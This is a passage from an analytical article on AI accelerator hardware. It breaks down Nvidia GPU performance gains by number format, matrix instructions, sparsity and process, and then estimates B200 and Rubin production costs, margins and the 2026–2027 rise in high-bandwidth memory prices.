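|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 only |
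| P100, 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100, 2017 | 125 | Tensor cores |
| A100, 2020 | 1,248 | Sparsity, with 8-bit integers |
| H100, 2022 | 4,000 | FP8 |
| B200, 2024 | 20,000 | FP4 and a second die |

Dally divides the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 into four factors: about 16 from number format, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from the manufacturing process and 2 from sparsity. In the 2024 version, which ends with the B200, the factor for format rises to 32 and the one for process to 3, and the doubled die area contributes a further factor of 2. The product of all five factors is 4,800, close to the measured 5,000.

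If Dally's factors are right, better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the 1,000-fold gain. But the H100 still has ordinary FP32 circuits like those in the K20X, so the gain can also be split differently, using the speeds of the two chips.

| K20X to H100 | Dally's factors | Ratios of peak speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Process, transistor count, clock and power | 2.5 | 17 (FP32 on both chips) |
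| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 7.4 (TF32 tensor cores ÷ ordinary FP32) |
| Number format | 16 | 4 (FP8 ÷ TF32) |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Both columns multiply to the same total, yet the factor for manufacturing and chip size is seven times as large in the second. Dally's 2.5 can't include the growth in the number of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, fitted a formula to datasheets of about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs:

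transistors = 4.99 × 10⁹ × (area ÷ node²)^0.877,

with area in square millimeters and the process node in nanometers. For a die the size of the H100's, it gives about 5 billion transistors at 28 nanometers, the K20X's node, and 106 billion at 5 nanometers. The H100 actually has 80 billion. So the same area now holds 15 to 20 times as many transistors. Tensor cores made each multiplication cheaper, but Nvidia still needed those transistors to build enough multipliers to benefit.

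Dally's factors are best read as estimates of how much each change cut the cost of an operation. The speed ratios are a better measure of how much AI chips still depend on manufacturing. Neither split is exact. For example, TF32 keeps fewer significant digits than FP32, so part of the factor of 7.4 comes from the change in number format.

Buyers also paid more for each chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that prices for the best GPUs grew 22.7% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in performance per chip over ten years, including the gains from FP8 and sparsity, is about a 130-fold gain per dollar.

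### Smaller transistors, more silicon and more power

By Dally's 2024 figures, speed rose 5,000-fold and energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so power per chip must have risen about fourfold. The B200 uses 1,000 watts, so the K20X would have used around 250. Power grew more slowly in the MIT data, by 8.6% a year for the best GPUs, or 2.7-fold over 12 years.

Higher power also explains part of the gain that Dally attributes to other causes. His factors other than die size multiply to 2,400, about twice the gain in efficiency. If each factor's gain came entirely from saving energy, the two numbers would match.

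The FP32 comparison gives a cleaner estimate of the underlying progress. The H100's ordinary circuits are 17 times as fast as the K20X's, and the chip uses about 2.8 times the power, so FP32 efficiency improved about sixfold in ten years, or 20% a year. This is in line with the doubling every three to four years that Sun and colleagues found across GPUs.

New process nodes still bring gains, but uneven ones. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives these estimates, with the 12-nanometer node set to 1.

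| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Moving from 5 to 3 nanometers shrinks a circuit by more than a third but doesn't reduce its power use. A full-size die at 3 nanometers would therefore need 57% more power than one at 5, so designers have to reduce power use in other ways or cool a hotter chip. CPU designers faced the same problem when voltages stopped falling.

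Adding silicon is easier to repeat. Nvidia put two dies on one board in the K80 of the early 2010s, but the connection between them was slow. The link inside the B200 carries 10 trillion bytes per second and lets software treat both dies as one GPU. A package could also hold four dies. But each die costs money, so adding more raises performance per dollar only if the price per die falls or the faster connection makes the chips more useful.

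Designers can also use less silicon for features that AI doesn't need. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of Nvidia's GPUs, which matters in scientific computing, peaked with the H100 and then declined, probably because Nvidia used the transistors for lower-precision arithmetic instead. AMD kept its FP64 hardware, and its best 2025 GPU is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format. Since the B300 has few FP64 circuits left, Nvidia can't gain much more this way.

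### Why matrix instructions save energy

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In a general-purpose CPU, this overhead uses far more energy than the arithmetic. In Dally's example, a phone-class ARM core uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to execute an instruction that adds two 16-bit integers, while the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

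GPUs have less overhead, about 30 picojoules per instruction in Dally's figures for a 45-nanometer process. That is still 20 times the energy of one FP16 multiply-add. An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the same 30 picojoules over more work. The matrix instruction in the table is assumed to perform 64 multiply-adds, as in a first-generation tensor core.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic, pJ | Total with overhead, pJ | Total per multiply-add, pJ |
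|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 36 | 9.0 |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiply-add | 64 | 110 | 140 | 2.2 |

The matrix instruction uses about one fourteenth as much energy per multiply-add, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. It also reuses its inputs. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because each number is used four times. With separate instructions, the chip would have to fetch two numbers for each multiplication, or 128 in total.

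This saving is nearly exhausted. Instruction overhead makes up 30 of the matrix instruction's 140 picojoules, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.27 (140 ÷ 110), compared with the earlier factor of 12.5. For the 8-bit version, which spends 160 picojoules on arithmetic, the largest possible improvement is a factor of 1.19. Larger matrices still reduce data movement inside the chip, which is why tensor cores have grown with each generation.

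### Fewer bits per number

Halving the number of bits shrinks a multiplier to roughly a quarter of its size. A binary multiplier works like long multiplication, where multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. An adder handles each digit once, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Dally's figures, again for 45 nanometers, fit this pattern.

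| Operation | Energy, pJ | Area, µm² |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |

Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts an integer multiplier's area 12-fold and its energy use 15-fold, while an adder's area shrinks less than fourfold. In a floating-point number, only the significant digits are multiplied, 24 in FP32 and 11 in FP16. The ratio of the squares of these digit counts is 4.8, close to the 4.7 ratio of the multipliers' areas.

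A whole chip gains less from lower precision than its multipliers do. Wires, registers and memory traffic shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and chips usually add up the products at higher precision, so halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed instead of quadrupling it. The B200, for example, is four times as fast in FP4 as in FP16.

The need for accuracy limits how few bits a chip can use for each number. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those are evenly spaced integers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Spacing the values unevenly can reduce the error. Dally calculates a worst-case error of 13% for a 4-bit floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic one, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before.

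Chips also represent numbers more accurately at a given bit width by giving small groups of them a shared scale factor. Dally describes a method with one scale for every 16 to 64 numbers, so that a few large values don't cause all the others to round to zero. An 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit per number. This overhead is proportionally larger at lower precision, increasing storage by an eighth for 4-bit numbers and by a quarter for 2-bit numbers.

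Using 4-bit arithmetic, an experimental 5-nanometer Nvidia chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on BERT, an early language model, with negligible loss of accuracy. The H100 reaches about 5.7 trillion per watt in FP8 with sparsity. But the test chip covers only 0.153 square millimeters and achieved that result at its lowest voltage. Part of its efficiency therefore comes from running slowly, which means it takes more silicon to reach a given speed. If its clock was then also at its minimum, 152 MHz, matching the H100's dense FP8 speed would take about 970 square millimeters of such circuits, which is more than a full-size die even without any other components.

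Storage can go below 4 bits more easily than arithmetic can. Rubin's 3.1-bit weights use a lookup method that Dally's slides trace to a 2015 paper. They save memory and bandwidth but not arithmetic. Some chips do calculate with fewer than 4 bits. For example, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's NorthPole supports 2-bit arithmetic. The survey also found that most AI accelerators still gave their best inference results, counting both speed and accuracy, with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

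Training needs more precision than inference because it adds many small corrections to each weight. If a correction is less than half the gap between adjacent representable values, rounding erases it. Developers who train with low-precision multiplications therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights and apply the corrections to that copy.

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and even if accuracy were no obstacle, only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Each halving usually doubles speed, so the remaining gain is at most fourfold, or twofold for a model that works well with 2-bit arithmetic but not 1-bit.

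### Sparsity

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that skips zeros can finish sooner. But if the zeros could appear anywhere, the circuits would use time and energy searching for them, and some would finish early and sit idle until the others were done.

Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have supported a fixed sparsity pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two, each with a 2-bit label for its position, and uses the labels to pick the matching inputs. Four 8-bit weights then take 20 bits instead of 32, and the tensor core does half as many multiplications.

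Developers have to change a model to fit this pattern, even if many of its weights are already zero. When half of the weights are zero at random, 5 out of 16 groups of four have fewer than two zeros. Developers must set some useful weights in these groups to zero and retrain the model, which is why, according to SemiAnalysis, nobody used the feature. The factor of two for sparsity in Dally's accounting was therefore mostly theoretical. Without it, the K20X-to-H100 gain is about 500-fold.

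Rubin's version needs no retraining, so it could deliver the specified speedup in practice. Dally also lists lower densities as a future direction. Keeping one weight in every four, instead of two, would in principle double the speed again, but it would leave the model with half as many weights, and each further cut removes more important ones.

### The memory wall

All of these changes speed up arithmetic, but the chip still has to load the numbers from memory. When arithmetic speeds up faster than memory, memory can limit performance, a problem called the "memory wall". Across all of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

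The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular job:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

Suppose a chip runs one layer of a language model in FP16 for 100 users at once. It loads each 2-byte weight once and uses it in one multiply-add per user. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip does 200 operations per weight, or 100 per byte loaded, ignoring the much smaller inputs and outputs.

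| 100 users, FP16 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Attainable speed, trillion FLOP/s | 200 | 335 | 800 | 1,920 |
| Share of peak | 64% | 34% | 36% | 48% |

From the A100 to the H100, the peak speed given in the specifications rose 3.2-fold, but attainable speed rose only 1.7-fold. After the H100, memory bandwidth grew faster than FP16 speed, and the gap between peak and attainable speed narrowed.

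The gap between peak speed and memory bandwidth kept widening in low-precision formats. With FP4 weights, a layer serving 100 users at once does 400 operations per byte read from memory. A B200 can then reach 3,200 of its 9,000 trillion FLOP/s, and Rubin 7,680 of its 35,000. Peak speed rises 3.9-fold between the two chips, but attainable speed rises only 2.4-fold, because it is limited by memory bandwidth, which rises by the same factor. To use all of its FP4 speed on this layer, Rubin would need to serve 456 users at once, compared with 281 for the B200.

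Serving more users together doesn't always solve the problem, because the chip must read each conversation's stored data separately, and that data grows with the length of the conversation. Reuther and colleagues note that generative AI has shifted work from matrix-matrix multiplication toward matrix-vector multiplication, which needs more bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

Loading data takes energy as well as time. By Dally's figures, reading one 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from separate memory chips. The last is enough energy for 580 FP16 multiplications. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* reports that applications generally become limited by memory once specialization reduces the time and energy needed for processing to almost nothing, and that many remain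 so even after programmers rework them.

*Defying Moore* uses this pattern to estimate how much newer transistors contribute by themselves. It divides a program's running time into shares limited by bandwidth, arithmetic and latency (waiting for results), then divides each share by its own speedup. From 12 to 3 nanometers, the article assumes that arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast while bandwidth stays the same, because manufacturers can attach the same memory to either chip. For a language model that spends 26% of its time on bandwidth, 64% on arithmetic and 10% on latency, the speedup is

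1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The latency speedup of 2.6 is the square root of the increase in transistor density. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no latency, the program would speed up only 3.8-fold, because the time spent on bandwidth would remain.

When tested on the step from the V100 to the A100, the model predicted a 2.3-fold speedup for BERT, and the measured speedup was 2.1-fold. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8-fold when the actual speedup was 1.2-fold. The 2.9 figure shows that better transistors help AI users much less when memory doesn't improve with them. It isn't a forecast of a whole new chip's speedup, because real generations also bring faster memory.

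### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that specialized chips will stop improving soon after transistors do, a limit they call the accelerator wall. There are only so many ways to arrange a given computation on a fixed number of transistors, and once designers have found a nearly optimal one, further gains have to come from more or better transistors.

To test the idea, they divide each chip's improvement by the improvement its transistors alone should have produced. The result, called the "chip specialization return", measures how well the designers used those transistors. A return of 1 means that all of the gain came from the transistors.

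| Application | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510-fold | 1.7 |
| Video decoding chips | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Reprogrammable chips running image-recognition networks | 9- to 24-fold | up to 6 |

In Bitcoin mining, moving from CPUs to dedicated chips brought an enormous gain, but almost all later progress came from better manufacturing. Neural networks did best. In a later post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote that returns in deep learning were still improving, but they expected those returns to level off as the field matured because "optimization gains are non-recurring."

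AI chips have since done far better than the older applications in the table. If the 17-fold rise in ordinary FP32 speed represents the transistors' contribution, the H100's thousandfold gain over the K20X implies a specialization return of about 59, or 30 without sparsity. Dividing dense speed by transistor count gives a rough version of the same test for recent generations. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are for integers because it has no FP8 or FP4 hardware.

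| FLOP/s per transistor | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5,800 | 12,400 | 10,800 | 11,900 |
| 8-bit | 11,600 | 24,700 | 21,600 | 52,100 |
| 4-bit | 23,100 | none | 43,300 | 104,000 |

Nvidia's designers have not increased FP16 performance per transistor since 2022, which is consistent with an accelerator wall. With Rubin, they more than doubled FP8 and FP4 performance per transistor, largely by devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. This can continue for a while, but only until low-precision arithmetic fills the space available for it.

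The paper's forecasts have held up less well. Fuchs and Wentzlaff followed the industry roadmap of the time in assuming that 5 nanometers would be the last process node, and projected that neural networks on reprogrammable chips would become only another 2.1 to 3.4 times faster. Rubin already uses a 3-nanometer process. They also assumed that GPUs would use at most 345 watts, half of what an H100 uses. The wall is therefore further away than they thought, but these errors don't affect the argument that specialization depends on transistors.

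### The case for more room

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, they argue that computers can keep improving after Moore's law through software, algorithms and hardware architecture. They call these the "Top" of computing, as opposed to the physics at the bottom.

One famous example is a program that multiplies two matrices on an 18-core Intel processor. According to Hennessy's summary, rewriting it from Python, a popular but slow language, in C made it about 50 times as fast. Dividing the work among the cores gave another factor of 7, arranging it to suit the memory gave 20, and using the processor's vector instructions gave 9. The final version was 63,000 times as fast on the same hardware.

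There is little room left for software to speed up AI's main operation, matrix multiplication, because Nvidia's libraries already use highly tuned code for it. If a training run achieves 20% to 40% of a chip's peak speed, perfect software could make it only 2.5 to 5 times as fast, though that would still be worth a lot of money. Dally reports that better software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years on MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests. SemiAnalysis found that better software improved the GB200's performance about 1.7-fold in one year on the workload it measured.

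There is also evidence that better architecture can substitute for newer transistors. *Defying Moore* proposes a 12-nanometer design called Galileo, which removes GPU features that AI doesn't need and moves data between parts of the chip before they need it. In the article's modeling, a 12-nanometer chip can outperform the A100 and the H100, which use much newer processes. This result was modeled rather than measured on a working chip, though, and *LLMQ* and the MI300X tests showed that even real chips can fall well short of their expected speed.

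Packaging may offer the most room for improvement, since moving data uses much more energy than arithmetic. Stacking memory on top of the processor would shorten the distance data travels, and Dally lists it as a direction for future work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also recommend better packaging and new kinds of memory as ways past the limits of chip specialization.

However, Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns. Like Fuchs and Wentzlaff, they expect individual improvements to run out. The two groups differ mainly on how many other improvements remain.

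### Is this a new Dennard scaling?

AI chips have improved at a pace similar to that of chips under Dennard scaling, when energy efficiency grew about 70% a year. Dally's 1,250-fold gain over 12 years works out to 81% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 speed of the best GPUs grew nearly as fast as the speed of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s.

Engineers could use Dennard scaling again and again, and it sped up every program without making the answers less precise. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally says that engineers a generation ago essentially relied on physics, while each new processor now needs new inventions.

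In November 2024, Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. By his accounting, number formats, complex instructions and sparsity had together provided an 800-fold gain (32 × 12.5 × 2) in the previous 12 years. He also expected a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models, but that would reduce the computing a task needs instead of making computing cheaper.

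An 800-fold gain is 9.6 doublings, and a tenfold gain is 3.3. At the earlier pace, the remaining tenfold gain would last about four years, until around the end of 2028, and Rubin already includes some of it. It could last longer if progress slows, and Dally could be wrong in either direction, since few people in 2012 would have predicted 4-bit arithmetic. After that, unless a new source of improvement appears, efficiency would grow at closer to the 20% a year of ordinary FP32 circuits, and that growth depends on transistors continuing to improve.

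## What AI chips cost to make and what buyers pay

Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to make, so performance per dollar depends on its pricing as well as its engineering. A seller's gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. The two effects can be separated:

performance per dollar = (speed ÷ production cost) × (1 − margin).

The first factor can keep growing as long as the technology improves, but a falling margin can help buyers only until the second factor reaches its maximum of 1.

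### The cost of a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two compute dies | $900 | 14% |
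| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

Nvidia publishes none of these numbers. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a plausible range, then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and added up the cost.

It assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 per wafer and that 40% to 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimeters. At 60%, about 39 of them work, so each working die costs around $440. Memory at $15 per gigabyte comes to $2,880.

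Packaging costs are harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't disclose what it charges Nvidia for CoWoS, the process that mounts the dies and memory stacks on a shared base. Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs.

When a finished package fails its test, Nvidia loses the dies and memory inside it. If 80% of packages pass, Nvidia needs 1.25 sets of dies and memory for each good GPU, which adds a quarter of the $3,800 cost of a set, or $950. Epoch AI's range for this loss is $420 to $1,700.

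A B200 that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $40,000 has a gross margin of 84%. If it sells for $30,000, the margin is 79%. Nvidia's margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these GPUs in boards and racks with lower-margin parts, and its company-wide gross margin has been about 73%. The $6,400 excludes spending on research, chip design and software.

Production cost per unit of performance fell much less than price from one generation to the next. Epoch AI puts the parts of an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, at $3,480. On that estimate, the B200 delivers 1.24 times as much dense FP16 speed per dollar of production cost as the H200. Per dollar of selling price, it delivers 1.71 times as much as the H100. The H100 should cost less to make than the H200 because it has less memory, so the B200's advantage over the H100 in speed per dollar of production cost should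 be even smaller than 1.24-fold. A good part of the gain at selling prices therefore came from a thinner profit margin.

### What a lower margin would be worth

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips with partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Neither Google nor Amazon publishes a margin on these chips, so the closest equivalent is what their partners earn.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earned about $5.46 billion from 441,000 TPUs in early 2026, or roughly $12,400 per chip. The number of chips could be anywhere from 261,000 to 628,000, which gives a price between $8,700 and $20,900. Epoch AI derived the number of chips from revenue and assumed prices, so dividing revenue by that number mostly gives back the prices it assumed.

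If Nvidia sold the B200 for $12,400, its margin would be 48% and buyers would get 3.2 times the performance per dollar. Broadcom's margin is probably higher than 48%, because the $12,400 is an average that includes the TPU v6e, a smaller chip that should cost less to make than a B200.

| Gross margin on a B200 | Price | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | $40,000 | 1.0 |
| 73%, Nvidia's overall margin | $23,700 | 1.7 |
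| 70% | $21,300 | 1.9 |
| 50% | $12,800 | 3.1 |
| 0% | $6,400 | 6.3 |

A margin of 50% to 70% seems a reasonable guess for custom chips. Matching it would give a one-time gain in performance per dollar of about two- to threefold, equal to two to three years of progress at the long-run FP16 rate of 41% a year. This estimate somewhat overstates Google's savings, because Google also pays its own chip designers and programmers.

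Competition could push margins down. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that Google's share of HBM demand will rise from 22% to 31% in 2027, compared with 42% for Nvidia (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A cloud company with its own working chip can also bargain harder with Nvidia.

But a competitor can't undercut Nvidia on a large scale without memory, and Nvidia has reserved a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia consumed 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly for memory. Much AI software is also written for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to other chips takes work.

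Nvidia's margin could also fall without buyers paying less. If memory gets more expensive and Nvidia absorbs the increase, the money goes to memory makers.

### Memory takes over the bill

Epoch AI added up what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components. Memory rose from 52% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and compute dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Spending on all components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

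Memory's share of the cost probably did rise. If only the price of memory varies, the share is 48% to 56% in the first quarter and 60% to 67% in the last. The two ranges would overlap slightly if every component's cost were at an extreme. The share rose mainly because newer chips have more memory, with 80 GB in an H100 and 288 GB in a B300.

In 2026 the price per gigabyte became the bigger problem. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) had predicted that HBM would get cheaper in 2026, because three suppliers were competing and buyers had plenty in stock. By December, TrendForce (2025) was describing a widespread shortage. Cloud companies had bought so much ordinary server memory (DRAM) that its price rose sharply, and some suppliers were moving capacity from HBM to server memory.

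HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and HBM needs three to four times as many for the same capacity. Suppliers renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but set HBM prices once a year, so HBM prices can't keep up when DRAM prices rise quickly. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a 58% to 63% rise in ordinary DRAM prices in a single quarter. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026), suppliers were already earning less from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of server DRAM in early 2026. That let them credibly threaten to make less HBM, and they asked for much higher prices in the 2027 contracts.

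Analysts usually quote prices per gigabit, an eighth of a gigabyte. The table converts them to gigabytes.

| Memory | Estimate | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E in the B200 | Epoch AI | $14–17 |
| HBM3E in the B200 | Bank of America, July 2026 | $11.26 |
| HBM3E, 2026 | Reported in October 2026 | about $12 |
| HBM4, 2026 | TrendForce, November 2026 | at least $16.40 |
| HBM4 in Rubin | Bank of America, July 2026 | $18.40 |
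| All HBM, 2026 average | TrendForce, November 2026 | $13.36 |
| HBM4 from SK hynix for Nvidia | Cantor, August 2026 | $32 |
| HBM4 in 2027 | Samsung's asking price, October 2026 | about $32 |
| HBM4 in 2027 | TrendForce, November 2026 | $24–44 |
| All HBM, 2027 average | TrendForce, November 2026 | $29.60 |

The Bank of America figures come from *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026), and the two figures reported in October come from *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (快科技, 2026). The investment bank Cantor heard its numbers from industry contacts at a conference, according to *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). The same contacts gave higher prices for smaller customers, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD.

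The estimates for 2026 are reasonably consistent. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 31% of 2026 shipments. If HBM4 costs $16.40 and the average is $13.36, the remaining 69% must cost about $12, which matches the October report for HBM3E. Epoch AI's $15 looks a little high. Bank of America's $18.40 is plausible for a Rubin built in 2026 but probably too low for one built in 2027.

Nearly all of the price increase forecast for 2027 comes from suppliers charging more for the same products, and little comes from higher production costs. HBM4 is harder to make than HBM3E, with larger dies and a more complex base layer, and TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) predicted its price premium before the shortage began. At 2026 prices the premium is about 37%. TrendForce expects HBM4's share to rise from 31% to 51%, which at 2026 prices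 would raise the average from $13.36 to about $14.25, or 7%, compared with the forecast increase of 122%.

Memory makers' profits support this reading. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). That margin covers all of the company's memory, not just HBM. If its costs stayed the same, the company could cut its prices by 70% and still keep a third of its revenue as operating profit.

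### The shortage and Rubin

Bank of America estimates that HBM costs $156,000 in a Blackwell rack and $382,000 in a Rubin rack. The rack price rises from $3 million to $6 million, so the added HBM cost accounts for only about 7.5% of the increase.

Ordinary memory matters more. A Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of it attached to the CPUs. Morgan Stanley prices the rack at $7.8 million with this memory and $6.7 million without it, which implies $1.1 million for the memory, or about $20 per gigabyte, more than Bank of America's price for HBM4. Bernstein's higher figure of $1.09 million for the HBM alone works out to $53 per gigabyte. That is above even TrendForce's range for 2027, so it may include a markup by Nvidia.

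The table gives a rough production cost for Rubin, estimated with Epoch AI's method. The estimate assumes that packaging and other parts cost the same as for the B200, that the packaging yield is 80%, and that the two compute dies cost $1,030 in total.

| Memory price per GB | Rubin's production cost | FP16 gain over B200 per production dollar | FP8 gain | Margin at $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
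| $15 | $8,300 | 1.37 | 3.0 | 85% |
| $18.40 | $9,500 | 1.20 | 2.6 | 83% |
| $32 | $14,400 | 0.79 | 1.7 | 74% |

At $32 per gigabyte, Rubin's memory alone costs $9,200, more than a B200 costs to make. The higher memory price turns a 37% gain in FP16 speed per production dollar into a 21% loss. Nvidia could still pay the whole increase itself and keep a 74% margin, provided that its $55,000 price includes the memory.

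TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) cites a GF Securities analysis that Nvidia is also responding by cutting the memory in Rubin racks, which could lower the associated costs by almost half.

Nvidia is reconsidering how many memory dies to put in each stack for Rubin Ultra, the next version. Samsung and SK Hynix both plan volume shipments of eight-layer stacks in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. An eight-layer stack has two-thirds the capacity of a 12-layer one but needs the same base die, so it costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, according to 박 (2026), *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Each eight-layer stack therefore costs 73% to 80% as much as a 12-layer one, and the same number of memory dies fills 1.5 times as many stacks.

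Some investors took the change as a sign of weak demand, but Cantor's contacts said Nvidia wants to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs and can't get enough memory for taller stacks. Either way, peak FLOP/s per dollar would improve while each GPU held a third less data, so that measure would overstate the gain for any model that needs the lost memory.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares are hard to reconcile with the rack estimates, in which memory is roughly a quarter of the price, unless the companies also buy enormous amounts of memory and flash for ordinary servers and storage.

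### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Compute dies are a small part of an AI chip's cost, but their cost shows whether newer manufacturing processes still make transistors cheaper. Epoch AI's median estimates of wafer prices are $17,500 at 5 nanometers, $18,500 at 4 and $20,000 at 3. TSMC negotiates prices with each customer, so actual prices could differ by $2,000 or $3,000. Epoch AI uses the 5-nanometer price for the B200's 4NP process, which belongs to the 5-nanometer family.

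With 39 working dies per wafer, the two dies in a B200 cost about $900 and the two in Rubin cost about $1,030. The B200 has 208 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion.

| | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $17,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of two compute dies | $900 | $1,030 |
| Cost per billion transistors | $4.30 | $3.10 |

Cost per transistor fell about 29% in two years, or 16% a year. The two-year fall could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, given Epoch AI's price ranges. The circuit areas in *Defying Moore* lead to nearly the same estimate. A circuit at 3 nanometers takes 64% of the area it needs at 5 nanometers, and the wafer costs 14% more, so the circuit costs 27% less.

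So transistors are still getting cheaper, though more slowly than when each generation halved their cost. This result assumes that Rubin and the B200 have equal yields. If only about 42% of Rubin's dies worked, compared with 60% for the B200, the saving would disappear. Extra silicon in Rubin would also reduce the saving.

Cheaper transistors save buyers very little directly. Cutting the cost of the B200's dies by 29% would save $260, less than 1% of a $40,000 price. The main benefit of a new node is that Nvidia can fit 62% more transistors into each GPU for about $130 more, without extra packaging. Designers can use those transistors to get more speed from the same memory and packaging.

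Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic, so advanced logic did not limit the supply of AI chips in 2025. Packaging has also had a lasting increase in cost. Epoch AI assumes $17,000 per packaging wafer for the version that Blackwell uses, compared with $12,000 for the simpler version in earlier chips.

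### Rental prices since 2023

Rental prices respond to shortages faster than purchase prices do. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rental prices in dollars per GPU-hour. The index combines many kinds of rental and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies.

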